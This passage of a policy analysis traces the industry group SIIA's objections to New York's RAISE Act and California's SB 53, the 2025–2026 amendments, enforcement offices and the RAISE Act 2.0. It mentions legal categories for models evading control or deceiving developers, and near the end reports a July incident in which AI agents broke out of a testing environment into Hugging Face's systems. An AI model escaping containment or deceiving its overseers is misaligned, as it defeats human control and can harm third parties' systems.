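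The experts Newsom commissioned gave some support to the complaint about the threshold, warning that tests based on a company's characteristics, such as its revenue, could miss small developers with powerful models. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Computing power is an imperfect measure too, as the AI Alliance had pointed out in New York. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring California's technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year. A threshold that satisfied all the critics in the industry would have been hard to write. The coalition SIIA joined in May wanted to spare upstart developers, and a revenue test does that, but it also exempts some of them from duties that their models might warrant.

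The complaint about trade secrets is less convincing. A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, but only as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Some risk remains once a state office holds confidential material, even if the law keeps it from the public.

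### SIIA's case against state laws

Lekas argued more broadly that states should not pass frontier-model laws at all, even good ones, partly because such laws create a false sense of security. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. He thought the bill could reassure the public while smaller models it didn't cover became just as dangerous. Newsom's expert group also warned that people might take published test results as assurances of safety, though it still recommended publishing them. People may well make that mistake, but a federal law with the same coverage would carry the same risk. Without required disclosure, the public would have to rely on whatever companies chose to reveal.

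Lekas also argued that state laws divert resources. The cost to California's government is modest. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that the state's justice department expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. If all fifty states hired similar teams, they would spend about $100 million a year, much of it on duplicated work that a single federal office would avoid.

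Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier developers were already doing. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because a rival with no safety framework would have more work to do. Still, if the largest developers already write these frameworks, the extra work of publishing them is unlikely to hold back their research. Writing slightly different versions for several states could be more annoying.

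SIIA had already raised fragmentation as an objection with Hochul. The forecast that more states would legislate was right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, covers three states with frontier-model laws by October 2026: California, New York and Illinois. However, the three laws need not be incompatible. Even in the autumn of 2025, a company could have met both New York's proposed deadline and California's by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives were in imminent danger. It would still have needed lawyers to work out whether each event met two different definitions. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025) said that bringing it largely into line with California's law was a step towards reducing the patchwork. States can reduce fragmentation by copying each other, although companies have no guarantee that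 they will.

SIIA had a stronger argument when it said that states lack the capacity to deal with national security. California's justice department planned to hire lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries. Such a team can check whether a company published its framework, but it would struggle, at least without the department's consultants, to judge how well the company had tested whether its models could help someone build biological weapons. States also have no general access to federal intelligence about who is trying to build such weapons.

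This matters less for SB 53 than it did for the June bill, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their own judgements. To enforce the June bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, New York's attorney general might have had to prove in court that a model gave dangerous help with a weapon. Even when he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom rejected the broader conclusion that California had no role in national security. A state can usefully collect reports even if it needs federal help to interpret them.

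Finally, Lekas warned that state laws create more places from which sensitive data can be stolen. This is true almost by definition, since each office that receives a confidential report is another target, but the size of the risk depends on what the office holds. Under SB 53, developers send *summaries* of their internal risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. A summary could still alert a hostile government to a weakness, but it is far less valuable than the model's weights, which SB 53 does not require anyone to hand over. The June bill created a bigger risk, because two New York offices could have asked for safety protocols with almost nothing redacted.

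States could also reduce the danger by sharing a secure system. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators. A shared system would probably be easier to defend than many separate ones, though a successful break-in might expose more.

### A federal law instead

SIIA wanted Congress to pass a federal law that preempted state laws on frontier models. If Congress only set minimum rules and left states free to go further, companies would have to follow both federal and state rules instead of the single standard SIIA wanted.

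SIIA has also supported a federal bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. In a statement published by Senator Todd Young's office, Lekas urged the Senate to move quickly on it. SIIA praised the bill for giving authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, and for creating places to test AI systems. Better tests would help with the measurement problem that SIIA had raised over SB 1047, but they would not replace a legal duty to run the tests or disclose the results.

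Supporters of the state laws mostly agreed that a federal law would be better, but replied that there wasn't one. "The optimal version is one that exists," Bores told Transformer. The House passed the ten-year block on state AI regulation that Bores and Gounardes had criticised, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in mid-2025, as Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) recounts. The vote suggests that Congress was not about to displace state laws, and New York's legislators could reasonably decline to wait, though it doesn't prove that senators would reject preemption in exchange for real federal standards.

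Newsom's office and Anthropic made the same case for SB 53. Meta called the new law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Uncertainty about whether Congress would act favours signing the RAISE Act, because Congress could still preempt it later. Developers would then have borne the cost of complying in the meantime, but SIIA would still get its national standard. If Hochul vetoed the bill and Congress did nothing, New York would have no frontier-model law of its own.

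After September, SIIA could have made the stronger reply that a second disclosure law would add less than the first, because SB 53 already required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and New Yorkers could read them as easily as Californians. On that view, the case for the RAISE Act rested mainly on the parts SB 53 lacked, such as the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the faster incident reports. Those parts were also among the more burdensome for developers.

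By 2026 the debate was about what a federal law should displace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. That month, more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states urged Congress to oppose any preemption. In a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), they objected that the proposed Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of any AI model, including laws about training on child abuse material, without replacing them with a federal framework.

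Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought more highly of the act's safety rules, calling them the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. But he thought the act as written would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

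## December 2025 to December 2026: the law that was signed and rewritten

Hochul opened the December negotiations by proposing to replace the RAISE Act's text with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, she treated this as her best offer, legislators could not accept so much weakening, and the talks seemed to have stalled. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace it. Time was also short because the Legislature had sent her the bill only that month, which started the ten-day deadline for her to act on it.

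The two sides settled on California's text with some additions. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15 days. They also restored the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and secured a new state office with broader authority than California's. They lost the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the test that used computing costs to decide which companies the law covers. City & State pointed out that the cost test would also have covered Chinese companies that earn less than American ones.

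Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". SIIA had also called the requirements broad in July, but it had called them prescriptive too, which is nearly the opposite of unspecific. Her complaint is closer to SIIA's older one about missing standards, but several groups had made that complaint, so the resemblance doesn't show that she got it from SIIA. Berman and Oberfield, two lawyers in private practice, credit technology companies and other interested parties in general with persuading her to soften the bill.

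Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). In the order, Trump warned states that they risked lawsuits if they regulated AI. Hochul presented the New York law as an answer to federal inaction and, with California's, as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. She was responding both to Trump and to the trade groups' complaint about fragmentation.

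### The 2026 amendment

Legislators introduced the chapter amendment, S8828, on 6 January 2026. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that the Assembly passed it on 11 March and that Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the original text seems to have been formally in force for about a week before the amendment postponed everything to 2027.

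| Provision | June bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training computing in total | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and more than $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
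| Kinds of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a model committing serious crimes with no meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks or certain crimes by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
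| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dedicated oversight office | None | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus fees |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amendment also strengthened parts of the law. It cut the casualty threshold by about half and made a model's escape from its developer's control a separate category of catastrophic risk. But a model made by distillation now counts only if its training passed the 10²⁶ threshold, so a company's smaller distilled models will often fall outside the law.

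As in California, frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. Under the text the New York State Senate published, the attorney general can seek fines only from large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would be legally required to report an incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

New York's law remains stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Its ordinary reporting deadline is much shorter, its maximum fine for repeat violations is three times as high, and its new office can make rules and charge developers for the cost of its work. It also requires a disclosure statement that has no equivalent in California. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors also counted it as a gain that companies must describe their safety plans "in detail". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York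 Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical, but the words "in detail" could still help the attorney general argue that a vague plan breaks the law. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, which is debatable because California protects whistleblowers and New York's act does not.

### What became of SIIA's objections

Removing the ban largely met SIIA's objection to duties before release. In the earlier example, a developer's own tests show that a cheap modification would let its open model guide novices towards a biological weapon. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have argued that the developer broke the law on the day it published the weights. Under the amended law, it may publish them if it follows its own safety framework, summarises its risk assessments and does not mislead anyone about the danger. It may also use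 the model in-house, but, as in California, it must send the state regular summaries of the risks from doing so.

Some duties still apply before release. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and a large one may not even develop a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The disclosure requirement is the closest the law has come to the "affirmative approval" that the coalition warned about in May 2025. But a company only has to file the statement and pay its fee, and the law does not use the filing to test whether the model is safe.

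The amended law partly met SIIA's objection about liability for third parties' actions. Companies now face fines for failing to publish documents, report incidents, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks, so a third party's crime does not by itself expose them to a penalty. They can still argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, as they could under the June bill. But legislators removed the three-part causation test, which had been the June bill's best answer to SIIA's objection. A risk now counts if it is "foreseeable and material" and the developer's activities would materially contribute to the harm. Companies may therefore have to assess misuses they can foresee but do not think probable.

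CCIA (2026) still complained in January that the RAISE Act held developers liable for the actions of third parties, and asked legislators to improve it before considering more AI bills. The June text was formally still the law, but CCIA overlooked its causation test, and the complaint applied even less to the pending amendment.

SIIA had the most success, at least in substance, with its complaint that the definitions made compliance impossible. The law no longer includes the phrase about models acting without a user's request. Most of the new incident categories require actual harm. The theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it causes harm, as in California. The one category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Companies will find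 these definitions easier to apply, but the state will receive fewer reports of near misses.

The amendments also addressed much of the complaint that the bill was too prescriptive. Developers write their own frameworks, and they no longer have to record every test in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it. SIIA might dislike the new office's power to require further reports and publications. In September 2026, Hochul went further and said the state could require safeguards like an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The amended law probably would not support such a rule, because it lets the office implement the existing duties and add reporting requirements, and an emergency shutdown mechanism looks like a new kind of duty.

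The amended law reduces fragmentation about as much as a state law could. It shares most of its definitions with SB 53, and it lets the office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A company using this option must send New York copies of its federal reports, and violating the federal standard also violates New York's law. These provisions do not address SIIA's more basic objection, that states should leave the regulation of frontier models to Congress.

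New York also copied two features of SB 53 that Lekas had criticised in October 2025, the threshold and the protection of trade secrets. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from New York's public records law, but the office may share them with other government bodies and can decide how much weight to give trade secrets when it does. SIIA did gain from the removal of the June bill's right of access to almost unredacted safety protocols.

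One of the coalition's odder complaints came true: the amended law exempts the Empire AI Consortium by name, as the March text had not.

### New duties and the industry's reaction

The disclosure statement and the fees were new burdens that had not been in the June bill SIIA opposed. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50 per cent or more. Each must also name three contacts for official inquiries. The fees divide the office's running costs among large developers, and the office will publish the names of those that have filed.

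A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes and any other penalty under the law. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which is trivial for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. The published list may do more to encourage compliance, since anyone could see which developers were missing.

SIIA does not appear to have published a reaction to the signing or to S8828. Other groups disagreed about whether the compromise reduced or worsened fragmentation. Tech:NYC thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California, which it said would give companies that operate across state lines clearer expectations. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network also thanked her for the amendments and said it shared the act's aim of greater transparency, but it worried that the act would add to a patchwork of state laws "for small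 developers to navigate".

Tech:NYC has the better argument if the law is compared with the June bill, though the network is right that two state laws are harder to comply with than one. But few small developers will have to comply with this one. A start-up that adapts another company's model does not become a frontier developer unless its own training passes the computing threshold, and even then it has only the lighter duties until it passes the revenue threshold. The network's tone was mild for a group that had advertised so heavily against the act.

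### Preparing to enforce the law

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) had hired its first full-time employee by September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the office opened its portal on 10 November and that large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. The new teams partly answer SIIA's argument that states lack the capacity to oversee frontier models, but DIGIT has yet to show that it can judge a risk assessment for biological weapons.

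Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed his state's own frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, and it also protects whistleblowers. New York's legislators had dropped both provisions from their bill in June 2025, after SIIA's coalition objected to the audits.

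Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows that state laws are converging in some ways and diverging in others. Illinois chose New York's 72-hour deadline rather than California's 15 days. Like New York, it requires an ownership disclosure statement, but companies must renew it every year rather than every two years. The Illinois duty to publish a safety framework does not begin until 2028. These differences are irritating for compliance departments but hardly enough to obstruct the development of AI.

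### No federal displacement so far

No federal statute or court ruling appears to have displaced the RAISE Act by early December 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the agencies that Trump told to act were slow. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department was late with its evaluation of state laws, which held up a possible disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission. The Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a policy statement. The Justice Department's first case under the order, in April, challenged Colorado's AI law, after Elon Musk's xAI had sued the state. Berman and Oberfield's prediction that New York's law would face challenges "early and often" has not come true so far, perhaps because the law's duties have not yet begun.

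The coalition's arguments reached Washington. Rep. Gabe Evans's office posted a letter to the Commerce Department about state AI regulation. The letter cites the coalition letter that SIIA signed in May 2025 and links to an early print of the RAISE Act, not to the text that passed or the one that replaced it. A federal law might not spare developers much paperwork. The Institute for Law & AI describes a federal proposal that would impose transparency and reporting duties similar to California's and New York's and require regular evaluations by independent companies. If Congress passed a similar law that preempted state laws, SIIA would get the single national standard it wanted, but that standard would include the outside checks its coalition opposed in New York.

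### The RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. It would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion developing their models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). This would bring back a spending test and cover rich companies with no products on sale. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices, and companies would report every three months on how much of their AI research they had automated. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

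The sponsors argued that recent incidents justified the bill. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed to one in July, when a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Even if the amended law had been in force, the developer might not have had to report this. No injuries have been reported, and an escape without injury or massive damage counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The June bill defined safety incidents more broadly and would have been more likely to require a report. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for broader reporting rules than for limits on computing power, which would be a far greater intervention than anything SIIA fought in 2025.

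SIIA does not appear to have responded publicly to the RAISE Act 2.0, but on 5 October it led a coalition letter about a set of AI bills before the New York City Council, according to CCIA's *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*. In testimony submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce on the same bills, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued that the Council should consider whether it needed them at all, given that the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act.
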